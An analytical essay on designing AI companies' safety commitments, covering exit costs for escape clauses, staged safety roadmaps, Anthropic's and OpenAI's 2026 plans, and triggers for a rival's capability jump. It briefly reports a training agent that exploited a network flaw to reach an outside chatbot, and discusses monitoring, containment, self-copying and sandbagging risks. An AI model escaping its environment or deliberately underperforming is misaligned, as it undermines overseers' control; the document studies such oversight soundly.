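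Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to limit a commitment in 1992. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In ordinary times the government doesn't think overruling is worth the penalty, so the banker's stricter policy stands. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann showed that this arrangement can be better for society than either a banker whom nobody can overrule or one whom the government can overrule without penalty. The proof assumes that the banker and the government both observe the crisis, and that the government can't quietly reduce the penalty when it becomes inconvenient.

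How strict the arrangement should be depends on whether temptation or changing circumstances is the bigger problem. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, found in a related model that a stronger temptation to inflate calls for a stricter or more independent central banker, while larger economic shocks call for more flexibility. Their evidence from 19 industrial countries was weak, with only one of four explanatory factors statistically significant. A rival's capability jump makes both problems worse for an AI company, because it is both a real change in circumstances and a strong temptation.

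### Setting the exit cost

An escape clause lets a party leave a commitment under stated conditions. The exit cost is the burden of using that clause, which can be money, delay, the need for approval or damage to the party's reputation.

Suppose keeping a promise costs a company x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only the company will know x when the time comes. Breaking the promise does harm worth 6 to society, of which the company bears 1, so society would want the company to break it only if x is more than 6. If leaving is free, the company breaks the promise whenever x is more than 1, which happens nine times in ten. If it also has to pay 5 to leave, it breaks the promise only when x is more than 6, which happens four times in ten and is exactly when society would want it to.

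| Exit cost | Company leaves when | How often | Average loss if someone else receives the payment | Average loss if the payment is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x is above 1 | 90% | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 2 | x is above 3 | 70% | 4.65 | 6.05 |
| 5 | x is above 6 | 40% | 4.20 | 6.20 |
| 9 or more | never | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The losses include the company's cost when it keeps the promise and the harm to society when it doesn't. A promise with no way out is better on average than one with free exit, and a promise with the right exit cost is better than both. The right exit cost equals the part of the harm that the company would not bear, here 6 − 1 = 5, so it can be set without knowing x.

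As the last column shows, an exit cost of 5 makes society worse off than either free exit or no exit if the cost is pure waste, such as months of pointless paperwork. Society loses nothing if the cost is a fine paid to someone who can use the money. In this example, an exit cost of 5 is better than a promise with no exit only if less than two fifths of the cost is wasted.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, reached similar conclusions about governments that promise to keep their exchange rates fixed. A fixed cost for breaking the promise, set at the right level, can make a government break it exactly when it should, but the cost must fall on the policymakers without hurting everyone else. A pay cut for the policymakers, with the savings going to the public budget, would do this.

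Obstfeld also found a serious flaw. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which raise unemployment and make the devaluation more attractive. The same penalty for changing the rate can therefore lead to the best outcome or to one much worse than a permanently fixed rate, depending on what people expect. A safety commitment may have a similar flaw. If rivals expect a company to give in after the next big launch, they have more reason to hurry that launch, which makes the company's promise harder to keep.

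A rival's jump doesn't always change the right exit cost. If the jump only makes the promise more expensive to keep, so that x now ranges from 0 to 20, the right exit cost is still 5, and the company will rightly leave seven times in ten. If instead the rival's model already makes most of the harm possible, so that breaking the promise adds only 3 to the harm, of which the company bears 0.5, the right exit cost falls to 2.5. A clause that reduces the exit cost should therefore depend on evidence that the promise now prevents less harm, not on evidence of lost sales.

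Lost sales also need careful treatment because, when customers move to a rival, much of the company's loss is the rival's gain. If this is true of half of x, keeping the promise costs society only x/2. That is never more than 5 in the original example, so the company should never leave, but an exit cost of 5 would still let it leave four times in ten.

### Freedom above a minimum

Another design gives no exit below a certain level and complete freedom above it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, derived it for someone who wants to save but knows that temptation will come. When planning, this person values spending c now and saving k at

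θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ is the real need for money now, which only the saver will observe. When the time comes to spend, the same person acts on θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, and so gives the future too little weight.

If needs follow a distribution that doesn't fall too steeply, the best rule the planner can set is a minimum amount of saving. For example, suppose the need θ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, β is 0.8, and U and W are logarithms. The rule then requires the person to save at least 44 percent of income. This minimum binds in the half of cases where θ is above 1. When θ is lower, the person chooses freely and saves up to 62 percent.

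The rule gives no extra room to someone who reports an extreme need. A tempted saver with a need of 1.3 wants to spend as much as an untempted saver with a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. No real need is greater than 1.5, so none could justify that much spending. For a company, the counterpart would be a fixed minimum of safeguards, with freedom to choose how much more to do. The argument assumes that somebody can enforce the minimum, that temptation has a known strength, that real needs have a known limit, and that outsiders can't verify the need. If outsiders could verify it, the planner could write the exceptions into the rule.

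Ambrus and Egorov (2013) brought penalties back into the same framework in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best contract can require deliberately wasting money, even when the need is greatest. In a working paper, they used this to explain why banks charge for early withdrawals from savings accounts and why many people pay those charges. A commitment can therefore include both a minimum and a penalty for leaving.

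Trade agreements have combined these tools for decades. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how a government may choose any tariff below an agreed cap but must verify its circumstances before exceeding it. Because verification is expensive, governments can make small adjustments freely and need verification only for large ones.

### What happens when one exit is cheaper than another

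Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two countries that agree to keep trade barriers low but face unpredictable pressure from their own industries. In each period, a country can cooperate, use an escape clause and pay a penalty, or break the agreement. A country that pays the penalty can return to cooperation in the next period with its reputation intact, but if it breaks the agreement, the other country retaliates permanently.

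The penalty for using the escape clause has to be high enough that the countries don't use the clause all the time, but lower than the value of future cooperation, or a country under severe pressure will leave the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner proved that some penalty makes both countries at least as well off as they would be under an agreement with no escape clause. Each country pays the penalty to keep the other's cooperation, so an outside institution is needed only to check and report that the country has paid, not to collect the penalty. The proof assumes two identical countries that expect to deal with each other indefinitely and face new, unrelated pressures in each period.

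Governments have had several ways out of their trade commitments. A country that uses the main escape clause of the world trade rules must compensate its partners or accept equivalent barriers against its own exports. A country that accuses foreign companies of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, owes no compensation. Between 1975 and 1990, American industries brought 92 cases under the main escape clause in US law and won protection from imports in 13. Between 1970 and 2001, governments worldwide used the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times. These figures cover different places and periods, but the gap fits the prediction that governments will use the exit with the lighter penalty.

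An AI company also has easy ways out of a commitment. It can amend its policy, define a threshold narrowly, or decide that a model has not quite crossed it. Making an escape clause hard to use will do little if these routes remain easy, so a well-designed commitment makes them all equally hard. Otherwise the company may abandon the commitment without ever invoking the clause. Some countries have formal escape clauses in their fiscal rules, but France and Germany abandoned European limits on their budgets informally in 2003, as Halac and Yared note.

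A commitment can also discourage exit by reducing a party's later flexibility. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied a rule that stops a government from using the escape clause again for as long as its last use lasted. This gives the government reason to save the clause for serious trouble. An equivalent rule for an AI company would limit how soon it could relax another safeguard after relaxing one.

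### Exit costs for an AI company

The simplest way to discourage a company from departing from a promise is to require public notice, as the naval treaties of the 1930s did. The company has to say which promise it is departing from, how far, and why. This wastes almost nothing and gives governments and users time to protect themselves. The penalty is damage to the company's reputation, which is greatest when people were relying on the promise and least when every competitor is giving the same excuse.

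A waiting period can postpone some of the harm without discouraging any exits. Suppose that the company must keep its promise for three more months before it can leave, and that the cost x and the harm are both spread evenly over a year. By leaving, it saves three quarters of x and feels three quarters of the harm it would have felt without the wait, so it still leaves whenever x is more than 1.

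Waiting discourages a company that wants to leave so it can launch quickly. If it would lose nine tenths of x in the first three months, leaving afterwards saves only the last tenth, so it will leave only if x is above 7.5. A wait also gives time for the shock to pass, or for a rival's demonstration to prove less impressive than it seemed. But the delay is harmful if the promise itself has become dangerous, for example because it stops the company from supplying a tool that defenders urgently need.

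A board vote costs little money, but it makes a commitment harder to change if the directors care more about the harm than the managers do, or will have to answer personally for their decision. Directors who care more about the harm resemble the strict central banker in Lohmann's model. A board that shares the managers' views and pay incentives makes the commitment hardly any harder to change. Some AI companies already require board approval for certain changes.

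Requiring an outside reviewer's consent to leave a commitment can do more, because the reviewer can check whether the company's reason for leaving is true. The reviewer would need access to the company's tests, some knowledge of the rival's model, and financial independence from the company. The reviewer could still make mistakes or take too long. If the reviewer can confirm the facts quickly, a further penalty may be unnecessary, since the aim is to prevent unjustified exits without punishing justified ones.

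The closest match to the worked example would be a deposit that the company forfeits to an independent fund for safety research when it leaves. Losing the money would hurt the company, but the money would still do some good. Legal penalties can serve a similar purpose, but they need a government.

### When the company faces ruin

Sometimes a company should pay the exit cost and break its promise. If keeping the promise would really cause society a loss of 100 and breaking it a loss of 6, the company should leave, and an exit cost of 5 allows that. Critics may object that a company close to bankruptcy will pay any exit cost it can afford, so exit costs fail just when they matter most. But a much higher cost might only lead the company to abandon its whole safety policy, as countries do in Rosendorff and Milner's model when the penalty is too high.

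A company's ruin may also cost society much less than it costs the owners, because its researchers can find other jobs and its customers other suppliers. And a company can easily claim to face ruin when it is only losing market share, so an independent reviewer could examine its accounts before accepting the claim.

The objection is correct about harms that exceed the company's value. Suppose the company is worth 100, keeping its promise would destroy it, and breaking the promise would do harm worth 1,000. It should keep the promise, but no exit cost can make it do so, because the most it could lose by paying is the 100 it would lose anyway by keeping the promise. This problem is real for AI, since few companies could pay for the severe harm that safety commitments are meant to prevent.

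The models also differ on what should happen under extreme pressure. Lohmann's model and Rosendorff and Milner's allow a way out in the worst shocks, while Amador and colleagues' model allows none. The difference comes largely from who can enforce the rule. Sovereign countries can always leave a trade agreement, so the agreement has to make accepting the penalty more attractive than leaving. Amador and colleagues' savings rule assumes a minimum that the saver can't escape. A company's voluntary policy is more like the trade agreement, at least while the company can rewrite it.

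For the gravest harms, a penalty for abandoning a commitment is not enough, and someone other than the company's managers must be able to block the decision. An outside reviewer could do this if the company had given up the right to dismiss the reviewer. The company can also reduce the chance of facing that decision by keeping cash in reserve and borrowing on terms that don't require a launch by a fixed date. Both are much easier to arrange before a rival's jump than after it.

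## How should a safety roadmap be divided into stages?

Safeguards are easier to build before a rival's jump than after it. But a company that finished every safeguard it might need would waste money on those it never used. Staged investment reduces this waste because the company first spends a small amount on preparations that let it finish a safeguard quickly later. The United States did this after 1963, when it kept a base and aircraft ready for atmospheric nuclear tests that it never carried out.

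### A small payment that buys speed

Suppose a full safeguard costs 100 if the company builds it now. The company could instead pay 20 for preparation, such as designs and trained staff, and another 90 to finish the safeguard if a rival's jump comes. Or it could do nothing and pay 170 for a rushed build after the jump. The safeguard is worth 200 if the jump comes and 40 if it doesn't. The real options formula allows for news that arrives continually, but here there is only one thing to learn. Ignoring interest, the average gain depends on p, the chance of a jump:

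- Building now gains 100 if the jump comes and loses 60 if it doesn't, which averages 160p − 60.
- Preparing gains 90 if the jump comes. If it doesn't, the company stops after the preparation and loses 20, because it would be foolish to pay another 90 for a safeguard worth 40. The average is 110p − 20.
- Waiting gains 30 if the jump comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages 30p.

| Chance of a jump | Build now | Prepare, and finish if the jump comes | Wait, and rush if the jump comes |
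|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −44 | −9 | 3 |
| 25% | −20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 80% | 68 | 68 | 24 |
| 90% | 84 | 79 | 27 |

Preparing is the best choice when p is between 0.25 and 0.8. It is also sensible for a company that has no idea what p is, because the most it can regret is the 20 it spent on preparing if no jump comes. A company that builds now may end up 60 worse off than if it had waited, and one that waits may end up 70 worse off than if it had built.

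But the preparation has to make finishing cheaper or faster. A strategy document may do neither, and then the company has spent 20 and would still face a rushed build costing 170.

A weakness of staging, which these averages don't show, is that the larger payment falls due just after the jump, when money and staff are scarcest. Suppose the company receives only 80 of the safeguard's 200 in benefits, and the public receives the rest. After the jump, finishing would cost the company 90 and earn it 80, so it would rather stop, although society would gain from the safeguard. The company can make this less likely by setting the 90 aside in advance or by accepting an exit cost for stopping halfway.

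### When there isn't time to finish

A rushed build may not be ready in time, however much the company spends. If a late safeguard is worth nothing, spending 170 on one worth 200 makes sense only if the chance of finishing on time is at least 85 percent. If the chance is lower, a company that hasn't prepared should not attempt a rushed build. Waiting is then worth nothing, and preparing becomes the best choice at a p of 0.18 instead of 0.25.

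A prepared build can also be late. The next table assumes that a rushed build would always be late, and that the company must pay the 90 before it knows whether it will finish in time.

| Chance that a prepared build is ready in time | Preparing is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 and 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.22 and 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.33 and 0.40 |
| 70% | never |

In the last row, the company should build the whole safeguard now if p is above 0.375, and otherwise do without it. Preparation is therefore valuable only if the company will have enough time to finish the remaining work. A roadmap could list how many weeks the company would need to complete each unfinished safeguard.

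After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI hurriedly rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without an internet connection. This work added to the delays it reported. The rush was caused by the company's own accident, not a rival's release. If OpenAI had isolated its training earlier, it would still have had to do much of the engineering, but it might have avoided stopping work already under way.

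### Which work should come first?

Work with a long lead time should start first, even if it isn't the most urgent. Suppose a safeguard needs a secure building that takes 18 months, software that takes six and staff training that takes two. If the company expects to have four months between a jump and the day it needs the safeguard, it should do at least 14 months of work on the building and two on the software in advance. The training can wait until after the jump. Early work is often slow but cheap. For example, the British navy lacked finished drawings for 16-inch guns in 1936, though drawings would have cost far less than the guns.

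A safeguard that is useful in every scenario should go beyond the preparation stage. If the safeguard in the first example were worth 80 without a jump, instead of 40, building it now would have an average value of 120p − 20, which is better than preparing whenever p, the chance of a jump, is above zero. Protection against theft of a company's model weights is plausibly a safeguard of this kind. A safeguard against a danger that only much stronger models would pose is better suited to preparation alone.

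In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for safeguards to stop its models from giving advice on biological weapons. The plan covered filters, access controls, monitoring and the response to new jailbreaks, and Anthropic switched the safeguards on seven months later. A company that began designing such filters only when a model neared the threshold would probably have had to delay the model or release it without them.

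### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic (2026) describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that a public target should push departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise postpone. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, public policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). The complete roadmap is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The public version omits some sensitive details.

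The goals are not binding, but some of the procedures around them are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain a roadmap and discuss any changed or missed goals in its regular risk reports. The company also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of completed or changed goals, so outsiders can compare what the company set out to do with what it did.

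| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what an isolated research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
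| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Align training and testing with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than all bounty hunters combined | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching it, because it was a research problem. The company compared its automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 contests and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The company judged the contests itself, and all the filters targeted biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical ones. Even so, the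 margin was large and the result came twelve weeks early.

On 5 May, ten days before the security project's deadline, Anthropic gave itself until 30 September to list what an isolated research environment would need. It had moved the project's people and money to a broad programme of security improvements, which it expected to bring more safety sooner. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

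Anthropic chose to favour work that helps in every scenario over starting slow work first, though both principles are sound. The general improvements would be useful whatever rivals did, but the delay of four and a half months was riskier than it might sound, because the list was supposed to show how long isolation would take. Until Anthropic had the list, nobody could say how late the company already was. By October it had built a prototype and begun to introduce some of the controls, but it had put little effort into the corresponding physical security.

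Anthropic weakened its alignment goal more than any of its other goals. Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. In February, Anthropic planned to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it changed the plan so that the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. It called this a clarification, but the change could make the public wait longer. In October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal.

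Anthropic had met parts of its earlier alignment goal. It had kept the Constitution public and included studies of models' inner workings in its safety tests. It had also checked a sample of its training data, and reasonably stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic had also planned to test its arguments for its models' safety thoroughly, partly by trying its methods on models built to misbehave, but it conceded that it had done less of this than intended. The roadmap of 19 October has no dated alignment goal, only a promise to keep the public Constitution up to date.

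None of the roadmap changes Anthropic recorded between April and October refers to a rival's release. The records show ordinary problems, such as competing projects and optimistic estimates, so they provide little evidence of how the goals would fare after a rival's sudden capability jump.

### Dates or capabilities?

With a calendar milestone, staff know when a safeguard must be finished and so when to start it, and outsiders can easily check whether they met the date. But the date depends on a forecast, which a rival's sudden jump can make wrong. If the milestone is tied to capability instead, the safeguard is due when the danger arrives, however fast progress turns out to be. However, staff may then have no reason to begin a two-year project until it is too late.

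Anthropic's roadmap uses both capability levels and dates, but they don't fit together perfectly. It lists what the company expects to have in place as its models improve, and suggests that AI might fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have reached most of its goals by then, but its target date for a broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027. If the forecast is right, some of that protection may arrive months after models that thieves would badly want to steal.

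A deadline such as "by July 2027, or before any model passes this threshold, whichever comes first" would solve this in principle. The date would make people start, and the threshold would protect against capabilities arriving sooner than forecast. The company could also move the date forward after a rival's jump, if it had defined beforehand what counts as one. None of this makes the safety work go faster, so the company would still have to hold back its model if it was about to pass the threshold before the work was done. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a promise to halt development in this situation as one of the features companies' policies share.

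Deadlines can also cause trouble when quality matters more than timing. Anthropic once had to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and explained that the extra days had allowed better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, but a three-day delay hardly justifies three more months between tests, during which a model could improve a great deal. A short grace period would have solved the problem Anthropic described.

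### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI divides its precautions by how it is using a model rather than by date. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards before OpenAI released a model with High capability and while it developed one with Critical capability. In November 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains the system's three stages.

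During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It keeps the model in an isolated environment, monitors everything it produces, and regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before employees start using the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can catch it misbehaving, because the model will then have access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, has outsiders test the most capable models, and reviews again any alerts from the employees' use.

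Before each new stage, the company reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions too, again with oversight from a board committee. The order makes sense in real options terms, because the company learns something at each stage before taking a step that is harder to reverse. An employee who finds a fault while the model is still inside the company can report it before millions of people have access.

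OpenAI has used its power to refuse a release, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Industry leaders were publicly warning about the dangers of AI at the time, which may have made the decision easier than it would be just after a rival's capability jump.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI also called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities appear at each level of capability and make rigorous arguments difficult.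 If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, it may stop training or cancel a release.

A safety case suits a staged plan because it sets out what the company must show without fixing the method years ahead. If a capability jump makes an old test useless, the company has to find better evidence. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough, and it could accept a weaker one when it is in a hurry. An outside reviewer would reduce that risk.

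Stages are safer if the company can stop quickly. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the research jobs running OpenAI's models and halts the models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop works through the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. The models' output also stops if the Control Room fails. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the 35-second delay, which occurs because computers briefly store their permission to run a model.

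People can take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. In the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, an agent in training used a flaw in the company's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if staff spent most of it working out what had happened. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that case. Both the switch and the automatic stop are useful whatever rivals do, and a company can build them long before it knows which emergency it will face.

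Reviews like these would not become outdated after a rival's jump, because they apply to OpenAI's next model whenever it arrives. But if nobody has started building a safeguard, it won't be ready when a review finds that it is needed. OpenAI does some early work through what its 2025 framework calls research categories, which are possible dangers such as models copying themselves to other computers or deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI develops tests for these dangers before it sets thresholds. If it also published target dates for slow projects, as Anthropic does, outsiders could see whether such early work was on schedule.

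### When should a goal change?

A good roadmap has to change as the company learns. A company with no fixed time for reconsidering its goals is most likely to do so when one of them gets in the way of a launch. Regular reviews make it harder to choose a convenient moment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal duties, requires a formal review at least every 12 months and an update if a model's capabilities change materially, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The second requirement will probably matter more, because AI can change a lot in a year.

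Anthropic updated its roadmap on six dates between April and October 2026, apparently whenever it had something to report. Its risk reports are a more regular place to explain the changes. The October update moved the plan towards more safety by adding goals for the physical security of data centres, because the company was building more of its own.

Changes that make a goal less ambitious need a restraint. In its policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making such changes simply because it can't achieve the goal. The word "simply" weakens this restraint, because a company that has missed a goal can nearly always find a second reason for dropping it, and may sincerely believe that reason.

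A more useful test is whether the company would have made the same change if it had been on track to meet the goal. Anthropic's decision to stop its routine checks of training data probably passes, since it had run the checks and found nothing new. Retiring the rest of the alignment goal is harder to defend. Anthropic had fallen short on testing its safety arguments and gave no evidence that such testing was less valuable than it had thought. It said only that it was reconsidering which goals would be most effective.

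The restraint should apply to lowering goals, not to missing them. If every miss were treated as a disgrace, managers would choose goals they were sure to reach, and the roadmap would list only work that staff were going to do anyway. The company will sometimes miss a goal it was moderately confident of reaching. It can then leave the original goal in the roadmap, mark it as late, and add a new date beside it.

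### Do goals without penalties matter?

Critics object that a company can abandon a non-binding goal without penalty, so the goal will disappear as soon as it is inconvenient. Mowshowitz complained that the roadmap's items are "public goals" and that even the policy's actual commitments hardly bind Anthropic. He found some good details in a mostly high-level plan, but nothing that seemed likely to constrain the company in an important way. The retirement of the alignment goal supports his criticism, since Anthropic dropped it in a single paragraph and there is no sign that anyone outside the company penalized it.

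Defenders can reply that missing a non-binding goal does have consequences, though small ones, because the company has to explain the miss publicly and employees who took the goal seriously will notice. A non-binding goal can also be more ambitious. Anthropic would have been unwise to promise unconditionally to solve a research problem by a fixed date, but it could set that as a goal, and it met the goal early. If every goal had to be a firm promise, the roadmap would probably contain fewer and easier ones.

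It is hard to tell how much the goals changed what Anthropic did. A company that sells access to its models has its own reasons to find jailbreaks, and might have built the same system without announcing a target. Anthropic evidently doesn't think a public date always helps. When it dropped the follow-up to its data-retention report, it said other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

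The company's best evidence that public plans create pressure is the effort behind the safeguards it switched on in May 2025. But its policy at the time required those safeguards before it could release a model past the threshold. The public plan worked in combination with a binding condition, which the roadmap's goals lack.

Anthropic could make its roadmap goals more binding without turning every goal into a promise. Its policy requires the board to approve changes to the policy's text, but requires only that the board see the roadmap. Anthropic could also require the board's approval to lower or retire a goal, and a replacement in the same area within a fixed time. This would add very little burden in an ordinary year. After a rival's jump, managers who wanted to move staff from a security project to the next launch would have to persuade the directors first and publish their reasons.

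## What event should count as a rival's capability jump?

A trigger is the observable event that switches a conditional commitment on or off. If a company promises to change its plans when a rival leaps ahead, someone must decide whether that has happened. The naval treaty of 1936 had a simple trigger, because anyone could see whether Japan had accepted the gun limit by 1 April 1937. AI progress is harder to observe, since a company can use its strongest models internally for months before outsiders learn of them.

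Companies also have reasons to distort the evidence. They gain by making their own models look weaker if reaching a limit would require them to slow down, and by making a rival's models look stronger if the rival's jump would allow them to relax their safeguards.

| Trigger | What it shows | What it misses | How a company could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Customers and attackers can now use the model | Models a rival uses only internally | Hold a model back, or treat a rival's minor launch as a leap | Anyone |
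| Benchmark or capability index | Performance on set tasks | Other abilities, and progress after scores reach the ceiling | Train for the test, or pick favourable tests | Outside testers who can use the model |
| Training compute | The size of the training effort | Better methods | Undercount or split up training runs | Auditors and suppliers of computing power |
| Pretraining loss | How well a raw model predicts text | Gains from later training | Change the data, the text format or the training goal | Auditors with access to the raw model |
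| Speed-up of AI research | Whether AI is making further progress faster | Leaps that have other causes | Choose a convenient baseline | Evaluators with access to internal records |
| Outside evaluator's finding | What the internal evidence adds up to | Companies that refuse access | Restrict access or redact the report | Readers, but only for the published part |

### Releases, test scores and computing power

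A public release is the easiest trigger to verify. It is also often the right trigger for misuse risks, because most attackers can't use a model the rival hasn't released. But it is a poor guide to how far ahead the rival is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

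This blind spot grew on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. While the pause lasts, a competitor that watches only for launches will learn nothing about Anthropic's latest progress. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its rivals. Its policy contains a competitor clause, which changes its obligations based on what rivals do, and Anthropic concedes there that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies.

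Outsiders can run a benchmark, or standard test, on any model they can use, but each benchmark is useful only for a limited time. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent legitimately. A trigger tied to MMLU would have registered almost none of the progress after 2023. Much harder tests have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

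An index lasts longer than a single benchmark because it combines many benchmarks and can add harder ones as models approach the maximum score on old ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A rival's lead of two or three points could therefore be measurement error. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's benchmark, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, showed a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. A commitment that defined a jump as a 50 percent acceleration would have applied under Epoch AI's index but not under METR's benchmark.

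Companies can build private indexes too. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, AECI, and added hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce an AECI score, even for a model they can use. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It attracts lawmakers because auditors can, in principle, estimate it from chips and running time. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times the pretraining of its predecessors, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for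 Frontier Models*, and OpenAI quietly retired it. The large improvements in reasoning came from reinforcement learning in o1, o3 and GPT-5.

### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, on which a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

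Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This would be a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as admitting that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but judging that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this.

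Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. A company knows a model's pretraining loss before it begins reinforcement learning, and long before release, so sharing loss figures promptly could give earlier notice of a jump than any launch.

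Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the examples he gave:

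| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3's loss was only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, but its capability score was 22 points higher. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, more than a year of progress at the old rate, but its score was only 10 points higher. A trigger based on loss could easily have fired for GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Outsiders also can't use loss to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead, because each company measures it on its own code. They can only compare how fast each company's loss falls.

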